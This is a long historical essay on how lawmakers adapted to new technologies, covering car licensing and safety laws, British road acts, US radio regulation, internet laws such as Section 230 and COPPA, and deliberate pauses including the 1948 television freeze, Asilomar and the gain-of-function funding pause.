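Half the states still had no licensing law in 1930, when there was about one vehicle for every five Americans. Twenty-two more passed one during the 1930s. A license was often little proof of a driver's ability, since only ten states introduced examinations in the same year as licenses. Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903 but did not examine them until 1952. Massachusetts began examining chauffeurs in 1907 and all other drivers in 1920.

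The states had models to follow. Rhode Island examined drivers from 1908, and a national conference that Herbert Hoover called in 1924, as secretary of commerce, led to a model traffic code two years later. Some of the delay was probably political, because by the 1920s a new examination would have annoyed many voters who already drove. In Collingridge's terms, states had missed the period when regulation was easy. A legislator in 1905 could have required tests with almost no political opposition, but had much less reason to think they mattered.

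Cities and engineers responded more quickly to the use of cars. New York City adopted written traffic rules in 1903, Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914, and by 1930 traffic engineers had a professional institute. A national manual on signs and signals followed in 1935. These measures dealt with traffic jams, which annoyed drivers every day, as well as deaths. Courts also began to adapt once injured people sued. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case about a collapsed wheel, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer could owe damages for negligence to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer.

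Deaths per mile driven fell by more than a third between 1921 and 1930, when most states did not examine drivers. Better roads, traffic control, sturdier cars and more experienced drivers and pedestrians probably all contributed. Total deaths still more than doubled because Americans drove almost four times as far.

### What changed in 1965 and 1966

By the end of 1951, traffic accidents had killed about a million Americans, yet the federal government had set no safety standards for the cars the public bought. Safety campaigns focused on careless drivers and better roads. Manufacturers favored this approach because it left car design to them.

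By then, researchers had a different explanation. From the 1940s, Hugh DeHaven and others studied how people survived falls and crashes, and showed that many injuries came from a second collision, when the driver or passenger hit the inside of the car. Seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapsed on impact could therefore save lives even if nobody drove better. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings on car safety from 1956. In 1964 he secured a law that set safety standards, but only for cars the federal government bought.

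Annual traffic deaths had risen from 36,000 in 1961 to 47,000 in 1965, and deaths per mile had stopped falling. In July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy questioned General Motors executives, who said the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit. In November, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for dangerous designs. The following March, the president of General Motors apologized to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader.

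The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to none in June 1966, and the House by 371 to none in August. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 9 September, along with a law that pushed states to run highway safety programs.

No single crash led to the law. Tens of thousands of deaths a year had not been enough, because each crash was a separate local event and people usually blamed a driver. The scandal drew attention as a sudden disaster can, and gave the public a company to blame. Harm alone is therefore a less reliable trigger for reform than "harm-driven" suggests, because somebody also has to trace the harm to a cause that a law can change.

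The earlier decades were still useful. Crash researchers had worked out what to require, and federal officials could use the rules for government cars as a draft. They issued the first standards for all new cars in January 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the law. Congress would have had much less to enact if the scandal had come in 1936.

It is hard to say how much the law itself achieved. Deaths per mile fell by about 4% a year between 1921 and 1960, before the federal government began regulating cars, and by a little over 3% a year between 1966 and 2014. But the law may still have helped, because the easiest improvements had probably come first and the death rate had risen slightly in the five years before the law.

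### Britain's thirty years at walking pace

Britain held road vehicles back by law. The Locomotives Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses. An 1878 law dropped the flag but still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead. In November 1896 a new law freed vehicles of less than three tons from these rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour, which regulators immediately cut to 12.

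Parliament did little in those 31 years to prepare for ordinary people driving cars. The 1878 law let counties license steam engines, and the 1896 law and its regulations dealt with lights, warning bells and brakes. The main institutions all came later:

| Measure | In force | Years after 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and driver licenses, without a test | 1904 | 8 |
| Compulsory insurance for injuries to other people | 1931 | 35 |
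| Driving test for new drivers | 1935 | 39 |
| Regular safety test for older cars | 1960 | 64 |

Insurance and the driving test came when cars were already doing great harm. Road accidents killed more than 7,300 people in Britain in 1934, the year Parliament passed the law requiring the test.

One reply is that Parliament had nothing to adapt to. Britain probably had fewer than twenty cars at the end of 1895, and nobody in 1865 could have drafted a sensible driving test for a machine that did not yet exist. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany only in 1886, so on this view the British delay lasted ten years at most, and legislators were right to spend those years on other things.

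The reply is largely correct, but it does not help the case for delay. It implies that a delay before anyone uses a technology produces few rules for it, because neither voters nor officials have a reason to want them yet. This is use-driven adaptation, and the simple calculation at the start shows no gain from delay in that case.

British legislators could also have learned from France, which had a growing number of cars in the early 1890s. From 1893 the Paris police required drivers to pass a test. Parliament could have copied this in 1896, or in 1903, when it required a license but no test. A country that holds back a technology can learn from countries that don't, as American regulators did with thalidomide, but only if someone looks abroad and acts on what they see. Nobody had told British officials to do this, because the Locomotive Acts were meant to protect the roads and other road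 users from steam engines. A government that delayed a technology to prepare for it might do better.

The delay did spare some people, since there were hardly any cars on the road before 1896 and hardly anyone died in a car accident. Britain also began with better machines than it would have had in 1886, because French and German engineers had kept improving them. British manufacturers started behind, though historians disagree about how much the Acts caused this.

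### Why speed is hard to separate from everything else

Starting late did not make British drivers safer. In 1930, road accidents killed about 32 people for every 10,000 motor vehicles in Britain, compared with about 12 in the United States, even though Britain had licensed all its drivers for 26 years and most American states still did not. The comparison is not quite fair, since Britain had more motorcycles and more crowded streets, and Americans may have driven further each year.

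In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed found a similar pattern across 20 countries. Using figures for 1938, he showed that countries with more vehicles per person had fewer road deaths per vehicle. Under his formula, a country with twice as many vehicles as another of the same population has 26% more deaths, and so 37% fewer per vehicle. Because all the figures are for the same year, the date cannot explain the difference. This looks like adaptation through use, as pedestrians, drivers and road builders get used to traffic.

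But countries with many cars had usually had them for longer, and were also richer, so they could afford better roads and hospitals. Since the 1970s, total deaths have fallen in most rich countries while the number of vehicles has kept rising, contrary to Smeed's formula. Laws, safer designs and better medicine must have reduced deaths by more than use alone would have.

The slow spread of electricity and cars helped most where people were already making decisions that took time. Factory owners could wait until an old plant wore out before replacing it, and wiring committees could fix a problem before it reached another hundred thousand homes. Delays in bringing electricity to farms and cars to Britain also meant that fewer people faced the dangers of either technology in the meantime. But slow spread did not make legislators require driving tests or regulate the design of cars, and it gave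 power companies time to gain influence over their regulators.

Neither history shows what would have happened at a different speed, because each technology spread only once in each country. Insurers also paid for mill fires, while victims often bore the cost of car crashes. That difference could explain why wiring rules came within months and compulsory car insurance took decades, even if speed had no effect. Institutions can also affect how fast a technology spreads, as when cheap loans sped up the electrification of farms and the Locomotive Acts slowed the spread of cars.

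The American states come closer to a controlled comparison. They all had access to the same cars, which improved at the same rate, but Rhode Island began examining drivers in 1908 and South Dakota did not until 1959. The pace of invention cannot explain this 51-year gap. It might still have affected both states, but comparing states that faced the same pace cannot show by how much.

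## Radio and the internet

Radio and the internet each went from novelty to everyday use in about a decade, but American lawmakers treated them in opposite ways. From 1927, a radio station needed a federal license, which it could get only by serving the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1997, the government announced that it would leave the internet to private companies wherever it could. Some laws on each technology came quickly and others took decades, but the slow ones were seldom delayed because nobody had worked out what to do.

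### The Titanic and the law of 1912

Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) says that a Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill for the American radio law of 1912, and that the bill had been reported out, before the Titanic sank that April. Howeth therefore rejects the claim that the sinking caused the law. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* makes that claim, and the law often appears on lists of reforms caused by disasters.

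Before the law, anyone could transmit at any power on any wavelength, and naval, commercial and amateur operators drowned each other out. In 1906, delegates from 27 countries agreed on common rules in Berlin, but in 1908 the US Senate failed to ratify them after wireless companies objected. In 1910, one company told a House subcommittee that it wanted no rules at all and admitted that its motive was selfish. In 1912, it was still arguing that "the art is young and should be allowed to develop unrestricted."

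A rescue led to the first American radio law. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog and called for help by radio. Other vessels took off about 1,650 people, and only six from the Republic died. In 1910 Congress required large passenger ships to carry a radio and an operator. Equipment makers supported the rule because it brought them customers. Howeth thinks the law delayed a better one. It put more transmitters on the air without regulating any of them, but it reassured the public, and Congress felt it had done its duty.

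By early 1912, voters had removed many of the companies' allies from Congress, and foreign governments had withdrawn an invitation to the next radio conference because the United States had not ratified the Berlin rules. The Senate hurriedly took up the treaty, which required a domestic law to carry it out. When the Titanic then sank, a ship less than 20 miles away missed the distress call because its only radio operator had switched off his set after 16 hours on duty. In July, Congress required ships to carry two operators and a backup power supply. In August, it passed the Radio Act, which required transmitting stations to have a federal license. Howeth judges that the disaster ensured the licensing law would pass but did not produce it.

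The law suited the technology of its day, Morse code between ships and shore. Senators did not want to give officials much discretion. According to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the committee chairman said that the secretary of commerce and labor would have to license anyone who applied. That did no harm while few people wanted a license.

### Five years of asking Congress

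Commercial radio began on 2 November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the results of the presidential election. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reprints monthly counts of stations, which rose from 28 at the end of 1921 to 576 a year later. At first, all stations had to share a single frequency.

Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, began refusing licenses, and in February 1923 a court ruled that he couldn't, though he could still choose each station's wavelength and hours. He opened about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to the larger broadcasters. Radio was still a risky business, and more stations closed in 1923 (298) than opened (249). When the channels filled up again, Hoover stopped issuing licenses despite the court's ruling, so newcomers had to buy an existing station. The *Chicago Tribune* paid $50,000 for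 one in 1924. By 1926, according to testimony in Congress, a labor federation that wanted a Chicago station faced a price of $250,000.

Hoover had no clear legal authority for much of this, and from 1922 onward he asked Congress for a new law. Members introduced dozens of bills, and from 1923 three of them passed one chamber but failed in the other. In his memoirs, Hoover blamed the success of his own improvised system for the delay, because congressmen kept telling him "it is working well, so why bother?" Kirkpatrick's *Regulation before Regulation* describes extensive rule-making by local governments in these years, before Congress acted.

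In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled that Hoover could not assign wavelengths or hours either. He did not appeal. On 8 July the acting attorney general agreed with the court, which left stations free to choose their own wavelengths. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) counted 732 stations on 89 wavelengths, or about eight on each. There were 129 stations using frequencies between the official ones, so each of them disturbed listeners on three wavelengths. Forty-one were on or overlapping Canadian channels.

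President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, less than eight months after the free-for-all began. The act created the Federal Radio Commission, which held public hearings in March and gave every station a new assignment by mid-June.

### Two explanations of the Radio Act

The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* gives the standard account, in which the court rulings led to chaos and Congress fixed it. On that account, this was harm-driven adaptation at its best, because the harm was only squeals and whistles on the radio and the remedy came within a year.

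Hazlett argues instead that courts were already solving the problem by recognizing property rights in wavelengths, and that politicians and established broadcasters stopped them because both would gain more from licensing. His main evidence is a dispute in Chicago. In September 1926, a rival station moved close to the wavelength of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, and WGN sued. In October, a state judge ordered the rival to stop. He explained in November that a station that had spent money building an audience on a wavelength had acquired a right to it, much as a shop does to its name. He told the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, the same distance that the commission later adopted for stations in large cities.

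Congress reacted within weeks, and in December both chambers voted to make stations sign away any claim to own a wavelength. Hazlett points out that Clarence Dill, the senator who wrote the final law, was fairly relaxed about interference, which he expected to be "righted as a matter of business". Hoover was usually eager to arrange voluntary deals between companies but refused to in 1926. Hazlett concludes that Hoover let the chaos continue in order to put pressure on Congress.

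Established broadcasters benefited from the law. In 1925 they had asked that there be no new licenses and no more time-sharing. The commission let the large stations keep their positions, declined to renew the licenses of 83 stations in July 1927, and refused to widen the broadcast band, arguing that listeners would need new sets. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

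These facts show who gained from the law, but they are weaker evidence of why legislators voted for it. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress deliberately rejected property rights, but think it did so because it feared that a few owners would control what the public heard. Congressman Luther Johnson argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, its opponents could start new ones, whereas nature limited the number of radio stations. Hoover had given a similar warning in 1924, well before the Chicago case. The law also barred foreigners from holding licenses, which is hard to explain as a favor to station owners because it reduced the number of possible buyers. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls it a myth that property rights would have worked better than the 1927 system.

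Hazlett is persuasive that a court could act quickly, since WGN got its order within about a month. Whether courts could have resolved interference nationwide is less clear, because the Chicago ruling was a temporary order from one county judge, and radio signals cross state lines, particularly at night. But both accounts agree that Congress understood the choice before it. Legislators had known about interference since at least 1910 and had bills ready from 1923. They argued mainly about whether Hoover's department or an independent commission should control the licenses.

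If broadcasting had grown more slowly, Hoover's improvised system would probably have lasted longer, and Congress would have had even less reason to legislate. Congress drafted bills during the quiet years but did not agree on one. Those drafts are why the two chambers could agree on a law within about three months of the Chicago ruling. Congress did not rethink the law in the calmer years that followed, and it re-enacted the whole law in 1934. Hazlett (2014) treats the re-enactment as evidence that legislators had got what they intended.

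If lawmakers intended the law to prevent concentrated control of radio, it failed for a long time. By the end of 1938, two networks, NBC and CBS, controlled more than 85% of the country's nighttime broadcasting power. Regulators did not write rules to loosen the networks' hold on local stations until 1941, and the Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1943.

### Choosing not to regulate the internet

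In July 1997 the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of 18 federal agencies under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Bill Clinton. The framework argued that the technology was changing so fast that rules, especially those about particular technologies, would probably be out of date by the time governments passed them. It therefore recommended that governments let companies regulate themselves where possible, and otherwise provide a simple legal basis for contracts, competition, privacy and intellectual property. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet.

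Magaziner called the framework a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). But the administration wanted countries to agree quickly not to charge tariffs on anything delivered online, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to governments' own rules, which become hard to remove. Waiting to regulate companies also lets vested interests form, and some of them will later oppose regulation.

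Meanwhile, Congress was passing internet laws quite quickly. Each of the three most important responded to a problem that had already come up.

The first concerned liability. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous post that accused an investment firm of fraud. He reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened what its users wrote. In an earlier case, a court had found that a rival service that screened nothing was not liable, so companies seemed safer if they ignored what people posted. Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write and protects the service when it removes material in good faith.

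The second was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, which carried out two international treaties of December 1996. It protects a website from paying damages for its users' copying if the site takes down material when the copyright owner complains. It also bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

The third law protected children's privacy. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported that 89% of the children's websites it examined collected personal information from children, while only 23% told children to ask their parents first. In October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a site collects personal information from a child under 13.

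### Laws that took decades

European governments were early to regulate computerized records. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and the European Union adopted a directive in 1995. But each country wrote and enforced its own version, and penalties were small. In Britain the maximum fine was still £500,000 in 2018, which meant little to Facebook. The European Commission proposed a stronger, uniform law in January 2012. Amid intense lobbying, members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data the US government was collecting from internet companies, which helped the law's supporters. The law passed in 2016 as the General Data Protection Regulation and applied from May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales.

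Sales tax rules took longer to adapt, though the problem was simpler. Shops in most American states add sales tax to the price and pass it on to the state. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* that a state could not make a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a store or warehouse. The case was about a mail-order company, and fewer than 2% of Americans had internet access at the time. The justices kept an older rule partly because mail-order companies had come to depend on it, and said that Congress was free to change it.

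For 26 years Congress did not change the Supreme Court's rule limiting states' power to make remote sellers collect sales tax. The moratorium it passed in 1998 dealt with other internet taxes. Online sales grew, local shops complained, and estimates of the lost revenue ranged from $8 billion to $33 billion a year. In 2013 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to let states collect the tax, but eBay and opponents of higher taxes fought the bill, and the House never voted on it. In 2016 South Dakota passed a law meant to provoke a lawsuit, and in June 2018 the Supreme Court overturned its own rule by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. By January 2023 every state with a general sales tax was collecting from remote sellers.

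Rules to protect children on social media have also been slow to arrive. Facebook opened to anyone over 13 in 2006. The age limit came from the children's privacy law, and many children evaded it by lying about their age. A 2011 survey of American parents by danah boyd and colleagues found that many knew about their children's underage accounts and had helped create them. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Utah passed its own law in 2023 and other states followed, though judges blocked several of them on free speech grounds.

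Britain's government announced plans for an online safety law in April 2019. Parliament passed it in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to work on it, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Australia's parliament took only about a week in November 2024 to pass a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, so by early December 2026 Australians had less than a year's experience of it.

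### Measuring these lags

In the table, mass use starts roughly when a quarter of homes or adults had the technology. The fourth column gives the year lawmakers, regulators or judges adopted a measure that dealt with the main problem or was a serious attempt to.

| Problem | Mass use | First law | Measure aimed at the main problem | Years after mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interference (US) | 1927 | 1912 | 1927 | 0 |
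| Network control of radio (US) | 1927 | 1927 | 1941 | 14 |
| Liability for users' posts (US) | 1997 | 1996 | 1996 | −1 |
| Online copying (US) | 1997 | 1998 | 1998 | 1 |
| Websites' data on young children (US) | 1997 | 1998 | 1998 | 1 |
| General data privacy (EU) | 2001 | 1995 | 2016 | 15 |
| Sales tax on remote sellers (US) | 1997 | 1987 | 2018 | 21 |
| Children on social media (UK) | 2008 | 2018 | 2023 | 15 |

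The date of the first law is a poor measure of adaptation. In four of the eight cases, that law came before mass use, and in three of those four the main problem remained unsolved when mass use arrived or for many years afterward. North Dakota, for example, tried to tax remote sellers in 1987, and the Supreme Court stopped it.

The figures also depend on whose problem counts, as Ogburn's estimates did. Before most Americans were online, Section 230 solved online services' problem with lawsuits. Someone whose reputation suffers from an anonymous post may think the law created the main problem, and would leave that row blank.

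### Whether the early laws were good ones

Quick legislation varied in quality even within a single statute. Section 230 was part of a law that also made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck that part down after about 16 months because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. Section 230 survived, and many people credit it with making possible sites that depend on their users' contributions. But the congressmen who wrote it were thinking of bulletin boards. It now covers companies whose software chooses what billions of people see, and courts have had to work out how far the protection extends. By the time this mattered, those companies were among the richest in the world. Congress has made only one major exception to Section 230, for sex trafficking, in 2018.

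The early laws aged better where Congress had arranged for somebody to revise them. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks. Phone owners won one in 2010 that let them install software the manufacturer had not approved. The Federal Trade Commission could update its rules on children's privacy, and in 2013 it extended them to photographs, location data and the identifiers that advertisers use to track people. But it could not change what Congress had written into the statute, such as the age limit of 13. Nor could it change the provision that a general website is responsible only if it actually knows that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

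The radio law of 1912 gave officials no room to adjust it. When broadcasting arrived, they could adapt only by exceeding their powers, and the system collapsed when a court ruled that they had done so. A law passed in a quiet period is therefore more useful if it lets an agency adjust it later. Legislators often resist this, as they did in 1912, because nobody can foresee how officials will use that power.

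Congress passed all three internet laws early in the technology's spread, but after some experience with it on a small scale. It had learned about the problems from a lawsuit, copyright owners' complaints and a survey of websites. A slower spread after 1995 would have given lawmakers more time with what they had learned, but a delay in the late 1980s would not have given them the same information, because hardly any of this had happened yet.

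### What the slow laws were waiting for

Lack of time explains little of the delay in taxing remote sellers, because states knew in 1987 what they wanted to do. Time did help remove one real obstacle, the burden on small sellers of following the rules of thousands of local tax authorities. From 1999 a group of states simplified and standardized their taxes, and some paid for software that calculated what a seller owed. The Supreme Court mentioned this work in 2018 as a point in South Dakota's favor, but the work had been ready for years before anyone could use it.

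Disagreement and lobbying explain more of the delay. Wireless companies held off regulation until 1912, and opponents in the House stopped the sales tax bill after the Senate had passed it by a large majority. In Europe the negotiations over privacy took four years because governments, companies and members of parliament wanted different things. Some of that time was needed, since a law for 28 countries takes a lot of drafting. But American legislators had the same years and could have copied the European text. The Federal Trade Commission first asked Congress for a general law on online privacy in 2000, and 25 years later Congress had still not passed one.

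Slower technology could make such fights easier to settle if it kept the companies small. In 2000, for example, Facebook did not yet exist and could not lobby against a privacy law. But slower technology could also make the fights harder to settle, because fewer people would be harmed by the lack of a law. In the sales tax case, the growth of online shopping increased both the lost revenue and the number of local shops demanding change. It also turned Amazon from an opponent into a supporter, because the company was building warehouses in so many states that it had to collect the tax anyway.

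Social media is the best example of a delay that came partly from lack of evidence. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers. In May 2023 the US surgeon general warned that nobody could yet conclude it was safe enough for them. That December a committee of the National Academies found that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Better studies take years, so more time should help. If social media had spread more slowly, fewer children would have been exposed while researchers studied its effects, and the researchers could have compared places that got it early with places that got it late.

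But much of the relevant evidence already existed inside the companies. Legislators saw Instagram's research because an employee leaked it, and they could have seen it earlier if a law had required the company to show it to regulators. Without such a law, outside researchers would have spent any extra years working with the data the companies chose to release.

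## Deliberate pauses and what was done with the time

People have occasionally stopped something on purpose and said what the time was for. Nobody slowed electricity, cars, radio or the internet so that lawmakers could catch up. Britain's Locomotive Acts slowed road vehicles, but Parliament passed them to protect roads and horses, not to gain time. The five deliberate pauses described below are all American and involve a regulator, a group of scientists, a funding agency, Congress and a company.

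| What stopped | Began | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New television licenses | September 1948 | 6 to 9 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | About 7 months, until a conference | 7 months, then 16 months under provisional rules |
| Funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Under a year | 3 years 2 months |
| New taxes on internet access | October 1998 | 3 years | Permanent since 2016 |
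| Police use of Amazon's facial recognition | June 2020 | 1 year | Indefinite since 2021 |

Only the scientists kept to their schedule.

### The television freeze

On 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the Federal Radio Commission, stopped acting on applications for new television stations. In 1945 it had drawn up a table assigning channels to cities. By 1948 it was receiving many applications, and witnesses had questioned the engineering behind the table. The FCC reasoned that every new station would make the table harder to correct, so in Collingridge's terms it was trying to fix its mistake while that was still easy.

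Much of the delay came from the FCC's decision to take up color television as well. The FCC published a new proposal in July 1949, then spent September 1949 to October 1950 on color and did not begin hearings on the channels themselves until October 1950, according to the chronology in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*'s printing of the final decision, *Sixth Report and Order* (1952). The color system it chose did not work with existing sets, and the FCC adopted a different one in 1953. WWL, a New Orleans radio station, applied for a television license in March 1948 and was still waiting in April 1952, when it took out an advertisement in that issue of *Broadcasting* asking for new stations "with a minimum of bickering".

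The plan that ended the freeze assigned more than 2,000 channels to over 1,200 communities and reserved 252 channels for education. The FCC wanted a fixed national table of channel assignments partly because small towns and schools could not yet afford stations, and commercial applicants would otherwise take all the channels first.

Those reservations are the best argument for the freeze, and they came about because it overran. The FCC's 1949 proposal reserved no channels for education. In 1950 educators formed a joint committee to ask for some, with the support of one commissioner, Frieda Hennock. In January 1951 researchers watched a week of New York television to show how little of it was educational. The FCC's next proposal, that March, reserved about 200 channels. If the freeze had ended in mid-1949, educators would probably have been too late. They were slow to use the channels, though.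 Kittross (1979), in *Television Frequency Allocation Policy in the United States*, counts 35 noncommercial stations on the air at the start of 1959 and 260 in May 1979.

The rest of the plan worked badly. All existing stations used channels 2 to 13, in the very high frequency (VHF) band. Those twelve channels were too few for the whole country, so the FCC added 70 more in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band. It gave many cities channels from both bands, a policy called intermixture.

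Existing sets could not receive UHF without an adapter, and many homes also needed a new antenna. UHF transmitters were weaker, and hills and tall buildings easily disrupted their signals. *The Darkened Channels*, a 1962 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how these weaknesses reinforced each other. UHF stations had small audiences, so the networks gave their popular programs to VHF stations. Viewers then had little reason to buy sets that received both bands, and manufacturers had little reason to make them.

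CBS had warned in 1949 that UHF stations would be at a serious disadvantage. The FCC's top priority was to bring at least one service to every part of the country. VHF signals travel further, so the FCC spread the VHF channels as widely as it could. It assumed that manufacturers would then start making sets for both bands.

DuMont, the weakest of the four networks, offered the only complete alternative to the FCC's plan. Its first version avoided mixing VHF and UHF in all but one metropolitan area. A later version put at least four VHF stations in as many large markets as possible, because DuMont believed a network could not survive without VHF outlets in most large markets. The FCC rejected both. Under its own plan, only 33 of the 100 largest markets got more than two VHF channels, and CBS and NBC signed up most of the stations in the markets that had two. DuMont had closed its network by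 1956, though it might have failed anyway because it also lacked a radio network to supply money and performers.

The winners were the owners of the 108 stations already on the air. Some had opened during the freeze because their owners already held permits when it began, but nobody else could get a permit for more than three years. The FCC let all 108 stay in the VHF band. Robert Jones, a commissioner who voted against the plan, later told the *Review* that the FCC had chosen its technical standards to fit almost every existing station, which he wrote "gave each such licensee a tremendous windfall". Even DuMont gained a little, since it owned the only station in Pittsburgh.

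The FCC's freeze stopped new station permits but not sales of television sets. The share of American homes with a television rose from about 2% in 1949 to about a third in 1952, and almost none of those sets could receive UHF. These purchases ruled out moving all television to UHF, one of the options the FCC had paused to preserve.

By May 1954, 127 UHF stations were on the air, but 54 planned ones had lost or given up their permits. Broadcasters in four cities that had only UHF stations asked the FCC to keep VHF out. It refused at first, because the VHF applicants had already spent time and money applying. It then took up the problem nationally, but meanwhile kept granting VHF permits in UHF cities. In 1962 Congress gave the FCC power to require new sets to receive both bands. Kittross reports that fewer than one home in ten could receive UHF before that law, and that the share did not reach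 two-thirds until 1969. In 1979, broadcasters were using 87% of the VHF assignments but only 31% of the UHF ones.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists called for the second pause in their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. They asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

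About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They disagreed at first. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now wanted to end it. One evening, lawyers explained that researchers and universities could owe enormous damages if somebody fell ill, and that the government might step in. The organizers stayed up to write a statement, and a large majority approved it the next morning. It allowed most experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed riskier, and kept a few off limits.

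The NIH committee met the day after the conference ended and issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned little but made containment a condition of NIH funding, as they still do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), an institution that takes NIH funds must follow them even in projects NIH does not pay for, and a local committee reviews the experiments.

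The biologists had strong reasons to finish the rules quickly. They were eager to do the experiments, and they feared that if they resumed without rules, somebody else would write stricter ones. NIH could enforce the rules because it funded the research. Berg later pointed out that most of the scientists worked for public institutions in the 1970s, so few had commercial interests to protect.

Biologists also gained the most, since they kept control of the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. The organizers had left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not accept the scientists' word, and in 1976 it imposed its own pause on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study the question. It passed an ordinance the following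 year. Congress considered more than a dozen bills, which many scientists opposed, and passed none.

The dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of the 1970s. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster, since there may have been none to prevent, but it is better evidence that a pause can produce rules that somebody keeps up to date. The guidelines had lasted half a century when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a policy on all biohazards. The current rules cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft would add naturally occurring germs that cause disease in humans, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

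### Gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research changes an organism so that it gains some ability. The policy dispute is about work that could make a germ more dangerous to people. Some scientists consider this work necessary for preparing for pandemics, while others consider it too risky to do at all. The dispute began over two bird flu studies that NIH had funded. Federal laboratories also had several safety lapses in 2014, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory.

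On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for such research on influenza and two other groups of viruses. The plan that the U.S. Government (2014) published that day was more specific than most. A federal advisory board on biosecurity would assess the risks and benefits and draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference on them. The two bodies had six months. Officials then had three more to write a policy, and the pause would end when the government adopted it. In a set of answers issued in November, the U.S. Government (2014) repeated the aim of finishing in 12 months and explained that NIH had first identified 18 projects that might have to stop; the final number was 21.

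The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months instead of six. It had commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics. Officials then took another 19 months to turn the advice into policy. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released its review framework that December. NIH ended the pause the same day the framework came out, through its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

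Under the framework, an agency that wanted to fund a project involving an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen had to send the proposal to a panel in the department. The panel applied eight criteria, such as whether a safer method could answer the same question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, called the framework "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see it working before the pause ended.

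By September 2022 the panel had reviewed only three proposals, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and the panel let both continue. NIH funded the third after the researchers changed their methods so that it no longer counted as this kind of work. GAO could not tell whether the panel was seeing every project it should, because agencies had to refer a project only if it was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced germ, and nobody had defined that phrase. The low number may mean that few researchers proposed such work, or that agencies did not refer all of it.

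There were other gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS was the only department to set up a review process, and that the rules did not cover privately funded work. By one estimate, private organizations do a quarter of American research on human pathogens. GAO's *High Risk Research* (January 2026) reported that HHS still did not tell the public how many higher-risk projects it supported.

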